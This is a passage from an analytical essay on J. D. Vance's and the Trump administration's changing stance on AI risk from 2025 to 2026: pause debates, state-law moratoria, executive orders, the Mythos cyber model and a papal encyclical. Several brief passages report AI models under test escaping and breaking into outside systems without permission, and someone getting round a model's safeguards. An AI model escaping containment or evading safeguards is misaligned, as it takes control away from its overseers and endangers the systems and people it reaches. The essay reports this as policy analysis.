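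Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said that people in the 1970s had predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers than there were then, doing somewhat different work. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and better pay, and spend their time on the last mile of a delivery instead of staring at a highway for 13 hours. Douthat pointed out that this assumed slow change by the standards of current predictions, and Vance agreed that he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". This counts against the view that *AI 2027* had convinced him, because in its scenario AI overtakes the best humans at everything in less than three years.

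Vance worried more about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young men and women were not dating, and he feared that millions of American teenagers would form attachments to chatbots that exist to give them a dopamine rush, and would find people with their own wants and needs unsatisfying by comparison. He said AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" in this area, and he had talked to the Pope about the dating problem that same day. He spoke about this for longer than about any other danger. He also said people might wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe and trouble in space had disabled communications.

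"I'm worried about this stuff," Vance said, and then volunteered that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, whom Douthat had mentioned without asking whether Vance knew his work. Vance did not say what he thought of the paper, and Douthat did not ask. Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the US government would be capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario" (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films).

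Douthat, not Vance, raised both loss of control and a pause. He also raised the usual objection to a pause when he ended his question by mentioning "the arms race component." He attributed that point to Vance, who had not talked about an arms race in their discussion of AI. In the edited transcript, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Vance said twice that he did not know, but he took up the objection. He explained that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He neither endorsed a pause nor ruled one out.

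Douthat had asked whether the government was *capable* of pausing. Vance's "I don't know" might mean that he doubted officials could agree on a pause and enforce it, that he doubted a pause would be wise, or that he preferred not to answer. The reason he gave was about whether a pause would be wise.

Returning to the Pope, Vance said the American government "is not equipped to provide moral leadership, at least full-scale ...", for the changes AI would bring, but the Church was, and he hoped Leo would recognise the challenge. This did not answer Douthat's question, because a pope cannot inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model. But it suggests that Vance thought the changes would be large. He had said nothing in Paris about the government needing moral guidance on AI.

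### An opening bid?

Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by the interview, though he thought parts of it were poor. He called the story about bank tellers a "zombie argument", because it fails once AI can also do the new jobs people move into, and he could not believe that Vance expected self-driving trucks to still employ as many drivers. But he felt that Vance was giving his own opinions about chatbots, and that by the end Vance was thinking fairly reasonably about the most important questions. Mowshowitz treated the answer as an opening bid, in which Vance would agree to a pause if one proved necessary and China joined in. He was content with that, as long as the United States was willing to ask China. But this is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and Vance never said that he would agree to a pause.

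In an online debate about the scenario later in 2025, one participant made a fuller case for optimism. The participant argued that officials in Washington had for more than a decade approached almost every new technology as a contest with China, and that most of them regarded AI as an important product in which America should lead, much like drones. Given that outlook, a vice president could have been expected to dismiss a question about slowing down. Vance had treated a pause as conceivable and gone straight to the practical difficulty, which suggested to the participant that he had some grasp of how AI might escape human control. On this view, his question about China was a serious one that people who want a pause also have to ask. Kokotajlo's group later built most of *Plan A* around the answer.

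The comparison with Vance's February speech in Paris gives this reading some support. There he said that choosing to hold back on AI would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. In May, when Douthat asked him directly about holding back, he said he did not know. Part of the difference must come from the audience. In Paris he was addressing foreign governments he accused of "tightening the screws" on American companies, while in Rome he was talking to a conservative columnist who shares his religion. But he could still have repeated his Paris answer to Douthat.

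### Or a closed question?

The critic told the optimist that *AI 2027* had failed completely with one of the readers who mattered most. The scenario was presumably meant to make officials take a pause seriously, but the vice president treated a pause as something that might hand victory to China. The critic blamed the writing, because so much of the plot concerns a race with a Chinese company that only someone already committed to AI safety would finish it thinking mainly about safety. The optimist replied that *AI 2027* had not invented the race, and that a pause obviously would hurt America in it. The critic answered that if policymakers have to choose between a pause and a Chinese victory, the pause will lose every time, and that someone who wanted to make them resist all regulation would offer them exactly that choice.

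This argument does not depend on Vance being insincere, which makes it stronger than it first appears. He could have been thoroughly alarmed by what he read and still have come away with a reply to use against any proposal to slow down.

Vance's wording also supports the critic. He feared AI "mediated" by the People's Republic of China, which implies that someone in Beijing would control it. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the Chinese systems are misaligned, so China's leaders would not be in control even if China took the lead. Vance may have accepted that AI would become extremely powerful but missed, or rejected, the claim that nobody might be able to steer it. That would be consistent with his sabre analogy in Paris, in which the danger depended on who held the weapon. But he was speaking off the cuff, and a single phrase is weak evidence of what he had taken from a long document. It is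 also unclear how expecting relatively slow change fits with imagining AI enslaving a country, though perhaps he had not yet considered the two ideas together.

### Would a pause hand China the lead?

Vance put the argument as a question, in about two sentences, and did not say how long a pause he had in mind, though the length matters a great deal. If the United States were nine months ahead and China continued at the same speed, a three-month American pause would leave a six-month lead, and China would get ahead only if the pause lasted more than nine months. A pause would also slow Chinese developers if they depend partly on copying American models.

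On the other hand, no president can measure the lead that precisely. It looked small in early 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Stanford HAI noted that this had intensified the focus on competition before the Paris summit. A pause might also be hard to end on schedule. If officials stopped development because a system was misbehaving, and nobody had found the cause after three months, they would have to choose between resuming with the fault still there and losing the lead.

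The argument is therefore strong against a long American pause with no fixed end and fairly weak against a short one that begins while the country is ahead. It has little force against pre-release testing that takes a few weeks, unless the tests cause serious delays. Vance also mentioned only the danger from China, which is half of the case Douthat described. If American AI really were getting out of control, carrying on would not be a safe way to stay ahead, and a president would have to compare the danger from China with the danger from the American system.

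### What the answer can and cannot show

The optimists and the critic disagree about whether Vance's conditional "I don't know" showed a shift from his starting position or was a polite way to close the question. There were four possible outcomes: both the United States and China pause, neither does, only the United States does, or only China does. Vance commented on a pause by the United States alone, which he considered terrible. Hardly anyone disagrees, and Mowshowitz himself called a unilateral pause "a rough ask".

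Vance's answer could be an opening bid only if he also preferred a joint pause to a continued race, at least when AI was getting out of control. If China's leaders shared that preference, the two countries would be in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each would cooperate if it were confident that the other would, so inspections and other ways of building confidence could change the result. But Vance's answer is also compatible with wanting the United States to keep going even if China had stopped, in order to win. If China's leaders felt the same way, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and promises alone would achieve nothing.

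It was also an easy answer to give. A vice president who privately thought takeover stories were silly could have said the same thing to be agreeable, and so could one who was frightened but did not want to take a position before the president did. The answer should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of which one he is. He also volunteered that he had read the scenario, which counts for more, because a man who thought it ridiculous would have had little reason to mention it, or would have joked about it. Still, this shows only that he was interested in the scenario, not that he agreed with it.

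His later conduct could give more evidence of what he meant. If he meant the condition seriously, he would want to know whether it could be met, and might ask intelligence agencies how China would respond, support research on ways to verify a pause, or raise the subject with a Chinese official. Much of that would happen in private. If he meant to close the question, he would either drop the subject or start citing China as a reason to reject much smaller measures. The public record of AI policy for the rest of 2025 does show what the administration was willing to do and, in one case, what Vance thought about it.

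### The moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May, the day after the *Times* published the interview, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). House Republicans had added the moratorium before Douthat interviewed Vance, so the interview could not have prompted it. But the moratorium gave Vance an early chance to act on any new worries about AI. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the states were the most likely source of binding rules on AI companies.

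On 7 June Vance discussed the moratorium with the comedian Theo Von, who thought it sounded "really sketchy" (Media Matters, *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Vance said he usually had strong views but could "go both ways" on this. He did not want California's progressive rules to govern AI, and recalled searches that had produced a black George Washington. But he also wanted to keep AI from stealing the work of country musicians in Nashville, and said the moratorium would stop states from protecting artists even if the federal government was not protecting them. He correctly predicted that the moratorium would not survive.

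Vance did not mention AI getting out of control in that exchange. A comedian's podcast may not be the natural place for it, but Von had just given him a reasonable opening by saying that the provision felt scary. He could also have reached the subject through his own reasoning, since if states should be free to protect musicians when Washington does not, they should presumably be free to protect people from dangerous AI systems too. The omission is probably the best evidence from 2025 that the scenario had not changed how he thought about policy, although two and a half weeks is a short time and he may not have seen a state law as a remedy for that kind of danger.

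David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, strongly supported the moratorium, partly to keep fear of AI from shaping the law. Axios (2025) reported that he said it would help to prevent "AI Doomerism". Vance was less enthusiastic than Sacks, but his reservations were about country music rather than fear of AI.

The opposition was just as mixed. Steve Bannon and other populist conservatives opposed the moratorium, and the activist Mike Davis warned that it would let technology companies censor conservatives. The House Freedom Caucus wanted it out of the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's musicians, and Democrats such as Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey planned to fight it with amendments. Senator Ted Cruz, its main defender, had tied it to federal money for broadband. To get it past the Senate's rules for budget bills, the drafters renamed the "moratorium"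 a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025), so in Washington that June "AI pause" could mean a pause in regulating AI.

Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some kinds of law, but the deal fell apart during the final round of amendments. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it (Inside Privacy). Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributes the result to arguments about consumer protection and state sovereignty, while MarketBeat's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* stresses a Republican split over the power of Big Tech. People worried about losing control of AI wanted this outcome, but it came about mostly because of people with other concerns.

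On 1 July Vance cast the tie-breaking vote that passed the bill without the moratorium. This does not show that he supported state AI laws, because the tie was over the whole package of taxes and spending, and senators had already removed the moratorium. They did so by a margin of 98 votes, so his noncommittal remarks on Von's podcast probably did not affect the result, even if they made it easier for some Republicans to vote against the provision.

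### The AI Action Plan

The administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July at "Winning the AI Race", an event hosted by the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-presents, and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Fortune (2025) reports that the hosts interviewed Vance on stage, along with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In his preamble to the plan, quoted in Carvao (2025), Trump describes global competitors racing to exploit AI and calls the American response a "national security imperative".

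Most of the plan's 28 pages are about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. The plan also acknowledges that developers do not fully understand how their most advanced models work, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling them, though not a pause. It also calls for a government centre to evaluate frontier models, the most capable in existence, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

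The timing makes it hard to credit those passages to Vance's recent reading of *AI 2027*. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, and the White House stopped taking public comments in mid-March, before the scenario came out. The centre that was to do the evaluations already existed, as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute under a new name. Vance had told the Paris audience that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and it did. He may still have argued for a few sentences between May and July, but showing that would require drafts from before and after the interview, or accounts from the people who wrote them.

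In February, Brundage guessed that the administration might accept light measures for the most extreme risks, and that protecting AI from theft would have broader appeal than safety. The plan resembles that guess more than it resembles a response to the interview. He made the guess seven weeks before anyone outside the project and its reviewers could read *AI 2027*.

### The second attempt to override the states

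Supporters of the moratorium tried again in the autumn, when Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after meeting much the same opposition. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He could not repeal state laws himself, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to list the laws that were too burdensome. He also made some broadband money depend on a state's AI rules, and asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for a single national standard.

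In June, Sacks wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, and Vance was undecided. Six months later the president was trying to stop them with an executive order, which shows that Sacks's side had prevailed in the White House. The order gives Vance no task, so it is weak evidence of his opinion.

The order is also relevant to the critic's warning that the China argument would be used against far more than a pause. Trump justified the order partly by saying that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies could not win under fifty different sets of rules. He was using against ordinary state regulation the argument that Vance had used about halting AI development in an emergency. *AI 2027* was not the source of this use, since Vance was already linking regulation to American leadership when he spoke in Paris, before the scenario came out, but his answer to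 Douthat had done nothing to weaken the argument.

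## How a new AI model and a papal encyclical changed official statements in spring 2026

In December 2025 the White House was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Five months later the director of its National Economic Council compared new AI models on television to medicines, which companies must prove safe before selling. The main cause of this change was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, and not any speech or essay.

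Before spring 2026, Trump administration officials had publicly dismissed concerns about AI risk. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people to get rules that would suit it, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". When the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The journalist Casey Newton recalled these remarks in May 2026 in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and argued that the officials who made them were now having to reconsider.

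### What Mythos could do

Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user to do so", as quoted in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Mythos can also chain flaws, using one to reach the next. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that some of the flaws Mythos found had been in widely used software for decades.

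Skilled people normally need a long time to find such flaws. If a model can find them quickly, many more people can mount serious attacks, and a hospital that takes months to update its computers is vulnerable until it does. But defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to a limited group of partners.

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about AI security a week before Anthropic released Mythos, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes what seems to be the same call. A White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance, and he told the executives that the new models could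 disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he said.

The *Journal* cited unnamed people, but their account fits the fear about cybersecurity that Vance had described to Douthat a year earlier, so Mythos probably confirmed a worry he already had.

Other officials moved just as fast. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had summoned the heads of the big banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The meeting was awkward for the administration, which had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused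 to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

The government now wanted to use Mythos and to limit who else could use it. Newton reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to search Microsoft's products for flaws, while the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. The White House cited security and said it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the larger group of companies and its government customers, which Anthropic denied.

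### "Just like an FDA drug"

At the start of May the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the White House was discussing an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Named officials soon confirmed much of this. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, as saying that rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI and its "national security implications". Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything the model can do.

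These agreements continued a testing programme that existed before the scare over Mythos. Trump's AI Action Plan had given CAISI the job of evaluating models in July 2025, and the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements also built on earlier ones that the centre had renegotiated. Mythos probably made the new agreements more urgent and easier to defend in public.

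The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, made the boldest statement. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". He said officials were working on this "almost full-time" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so Hassett seemed to be describing a licence for AI models.

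His colleagues retreated almost at once. Wiles wrote on X the same day that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the testing agreements from its website without giving a reason (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were fighting over who should evaluate models. That may be why the announcement was deleted, but no official has confirmed it.

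### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order. He also now used competition with China as an argument against a voluntary test, saying that the United States was leading and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

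*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) uses a leaked draft to show how little the order would have required. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. The NSA would run classified evaluations, and a clause stated that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing. Even so, Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, had told a senior official that he feared the voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. He spoke to Trump in the day before the planned signing, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted".

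Not all of the industry opposed the order, since OpenAI supported it. Semafor also reports that the opponents found allies among officials at the National Economic Council, which Hassett ran, and among staff in the vice president's office. Vance had called for everyone to work together a few weeks earlier. His staff may have disagreed with him, so this does not prove that he opposed the order. But even after he expressed alarm in April, his office was evidently not committed to the main measure that came out of it.

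Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. The order also directs agencies to strengthen their computer systems and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials can share information about software flaws and fix them.

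Sacks praised the final order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The cancelled draft had also forbidden one. CSIS found the two versions largely similar, the notable change being a cut from 90 days to 30. It concluded that worries about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach" and doubted that the order would change what companies do, because the leading ones already had testing agreements with CAISI.

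That judgement is fair on regulation but a little harsh on the rest. The clearinghouse was new, and the order formally brought the NSA into testing commercial models. But four weeks after Hassett talked about proving models safe before release, the president signed an order under which a company could release a model without showing it to anyone. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, Mythos had opened an agenda window, but most of what officials had discussed was not adopted in the decision window.

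### Was it a "doomer moment"?

Newton's column appeared in the first week of May, before the retreat. He wrote that "sneering dismissal of safety concerns" had become something like "a mild panic", and that what Sacks had called the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check his argument, but he was clearly right that officials had changed their tone.

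His use of "doomer" is harder to defend, because the word mocks people who think AI may cause a catastrophe for humanity, usually because people lose control of it. The officials were afraid of misuse, in which a person does harm with an AI system that is working as intended. Vance was worried about attacks on water plants and Bessent about attacks on banks. Sacks complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and said it would not be one if everybody used AI tools to improve their security. Goldman also found that officials were framing the new evaluations much more around immediate national security risks than around existential danger.

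The signed order deals almost entirely with misuse. Its classified test measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention AI systems that deceive their developers or resist correction. On 10 June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI, which could make the other three worse. The order's test covers only cyberattacks, and companies take part voluntarily.

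The two dangers overlap. A model that can break into any major operating system would also be more dangerous if it were misaligned, because it might break out of the computers meant to contain it. So a test of hacking ability gives officials some idea of how much damage an uncontrolled system could do, but almost no idea of whether it would try. To learn that, testers have to watch how a model behaves when it has a chance to disobey.

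Newton also expected the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, to lose influence, but about two weeks later they got the order pulled. "Cybersecurity scare" would have been a more accurate name for the episode and would have explained why so much of the official response was about patching software.

### Review powers and political pressure

Some critics of the administration did not want it to have more power over AI models, even if the danger was real. Newton reports that they feared officials would reject models for giving answers the officials considered "woke", or would demand favours from companies in return for approval. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect. Görgen points out that intelligence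 agencies classify their evaluations, while the FDA publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court.

The order avoided the most obvious form of the danger by giving nobody the power to refuse a release. But the government could still get a model withdrawn without it. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Lutnick, who had complained a year earlier about censorship under the guise of national security, signed the department's letter.

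Accounts differ on why he did so. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the company called the flaw narrow and no worse than those in rival models. The White House said it had first threatened controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also describes bad personal relations, with one source saying the company and the administration "speak in different languages". None of these accounts involves a model escaping its operators' control.

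Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation and also blamed Anthropic for raising tensions, called the action "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Nobody has shown that officials were punishing the company, and the security concerns may have been sincere. But the case weakens the argument that leaving out a licensing system protects developers from arbitrary treatment. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more to contest than an unexplained letter, though this administration might not have applied it evenly.

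### The Pope on AI

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Pope Leo XIV published his first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May, four days after Trump cancelled the signing. He gave it the date of the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour.

In the 43,000-word encyclical, the Pope mainly argues that AI can be useful but is not neutral, because it carries the values of the people who design, finance, train and deploy it. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) lists some of the dangers he describes, including that instant answers weaken the judgement and patience people need to seek the truth. He also warns of "new forms of slavery". He calls traditional just war theory "outdated", partly because of AI, and asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military uses of AI.

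Leo told the audience at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed", by which he meant freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared it to nuclear energy, which must serve everyone. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reproduces the address, which comes closest to loss of control when he mentions autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", but people still choose to build and deploy those weapons. He mainly fears people using AI to dominate others. That includes many legal uses that a test for hacking ability would not detect, such as an algorithm that unfairly denies someone health care or a job.

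Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke at the launch, and the Pope thanked him by name and accepted his invitation "to walk together". The Vatican had been talking to technology companies for about ten years, and Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told PBS that Anthropic had been more willing than its competitors to take part. Some of Anthropic's critics might have seen Olah's appearance as a papal endorsement, although Leo repeatedly criticises AI companies in the encyclical. The appearance had a different meaning in Washington because Anthropic was then fighting the Trump administration in court.

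### Vance's praise

Vance became a Catholic in 2019. On 19 May, before the encyclical came out, he said he expected to agree with some of it and perhaps not with the rest. A week later he told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces", along with some of the coverage, and that it sounded "very profound". America Magazine (2026) reports that he also welcomed the passage on war, saying that new technologies mean "you have to update 'just war' doctrine". He had some reason to avoid the subject, because he had annoyed American bishops in April by invoking that doctrine in an argument over the war with Iran. OSV News reports that he then told graduates of the Air Force Academy that he wanted to "endorse" the Pope's concerns about AI and warfare.

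Vance went further in the NBC interview, saying that "if we make it through this successfully" it would be largely because the Church had given moral leadership (AFP, *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’*, 2026). The "if" suggests that he thought the stakes were high. He had told Douthat the same thing about the Church in Rome a year earlier, before the encyclical, so the encyclical probably did not change his mind about the Church's role.

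He also risked little by praising the encyclical. During an earlier dispute with Leo, he had told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president, as PBS reported. Someone who holds this view can call an encyclical profound without feeling any duty to legislate. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet* described him as torn between the Pope and Peter Thiel, the technology investor who helped make his political career, and raised the possibility that he was starting to break with Trump's circle. Nothing he is known to have done that spring points to such a break.

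No government measure can be traced to the encyclical. Trump signed his order eight days after its launch, but officials had written nearly all of the order beforehand. A presidential memorandum on AI and national security followed on 5 June, eleven days after the launch, which left very little time for the Pope to have inspired it. The memorandum called for an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, one of his main subjects. Another part conflicts with the restraint he asked for, because it directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

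Vance told NBC that AI raised profound questions about how people relate to each other, what skills workers will need and how countries will fight. Including the cyberattacks he had discussed in April, his worries were broad, but he did not talk about AI escaping human control in any of these remarks. In Rome he had been relaxed about AI's effect on work, so that concern seems to have grown. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), a profile published on 21 June, found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine he was not surprised that the administration had no plan for AI's effects on the workforce, because no country seemed to have thought one out.

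## White House statements and the voluntary accord of September 2026

In April 2026 officials feared that people would use Mythos to break into computers. Over the summer, AI models under test escaped and entered outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents within about a week of each other, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic and mentions a similar disclosure by Meta.

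These incidents came closer to loss of control than anything in the spring. The companies could still stop the tests, but a break-in could happen without anyone intending harm. Kingdon's problem stream had therefore changed before any politician made the September statements. A resignation, a set of proposals, a presidential rebuttal and a signed agreement followed within about three weeks, so this is the easiest of the American cases to trace by date.

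### A resignation, an essay and the president's reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

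Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt. Sceptics often suspect AI companies of talking about danger to make their products seem powerful, but a resignation would be an unusual marketing tactic. Hubinger's reply also made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Coxon was a problem broker in Knaggård's sense. He wanted people to recognise a danger, and others supplied the remedies. Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had announced that plan on 3 September, five days before the resignation, so Coxon gave him a new occasion to promote a solution he already had.

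On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which AI improves so that safety work can catch up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

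Most of this had been in preparation for months. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse in time to save his forest. Amodei was already asking for compulsory testing, three months before Coxon resigned. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs similarly prepare their proposals before there is an opportunity to pass them.

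His rivals agreed within hours. The blog post *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) sets out the sequence of events and quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI promising to admit independent evaluators as well. Elon Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." *The American Conservative*, a magazine with a following on the populist right, reported the news the same day in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026).

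Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to Amodei being the one to propose the solution. Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei had asked for governments to have a role, but only the step that companies could take by themselves was happening.

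Trump rejected the idea while he was in Ireland that weekend. He said slowing down would give China an advantage and blamed the concern on "negative forces", according to Grech. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the concerns a "hoax".

Trump had now denied the problem and ruled out the remedy, going further than he had when he cancelled the signing in May. Grech noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. Three days is a short time, and they may have been defending it in private. But their public silence is what one would expect if a leader's mockery makes a subject risky for people who need the government's goodwill.

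Trump's boast that he is the only guardrail may also have made it harder to blame anyone else for the next accident.

### "Trojan horse" and "Frankenstein"

Vance joined in that same week. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported on 15 September that Vance called AI companies' efforts to seek regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans should not be scared. Vance had voiced the same suspicion in Paris, but by September 2026 the leading companies were in fact asking for rules.

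A day later, reports appeared of a different-sounding remark by Vance. Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026) said in its Greek headline that he had, in effect, told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, and connected his comments with a former Anthropic researcher's claim that AI could destroy humanity. Two days after that, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) presented the remark in a headline as a warning, alongside a story about AI programs behaving in unexpected ways.

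Vance's Frankenstein remark makes better sense as a challenge to the companies to explain why they are still making their product if they believe what they say about it. Calling it a "warning" suggests that he had come to fear loss of control, and Frankenstein's creature does escape its maker. But his sentence was conditional and addressed to the companies, and in the same few days he was telling Americans not to be scared. Read this way, the remark casts doubt on the companies' motives, as the Trojan horse remark did, and implies no action by the government.

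The challenge has some force, because Amodei runs a company that is building the thing he warns about, and he has had to answer versions of it for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies in a parenthesis that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Readers may not find that very reassuring. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

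Vance's advice is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a one-sided pause that he had expressed to Douthat. If a national pause was too dangerous because China would continue, a pause by one American company would achieve even less, because its American rivals would continue too. He may not have believed that anyone was building Frankenstein, in which case he had no reason to think through what would happen if they stopped.

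### What the companies signed

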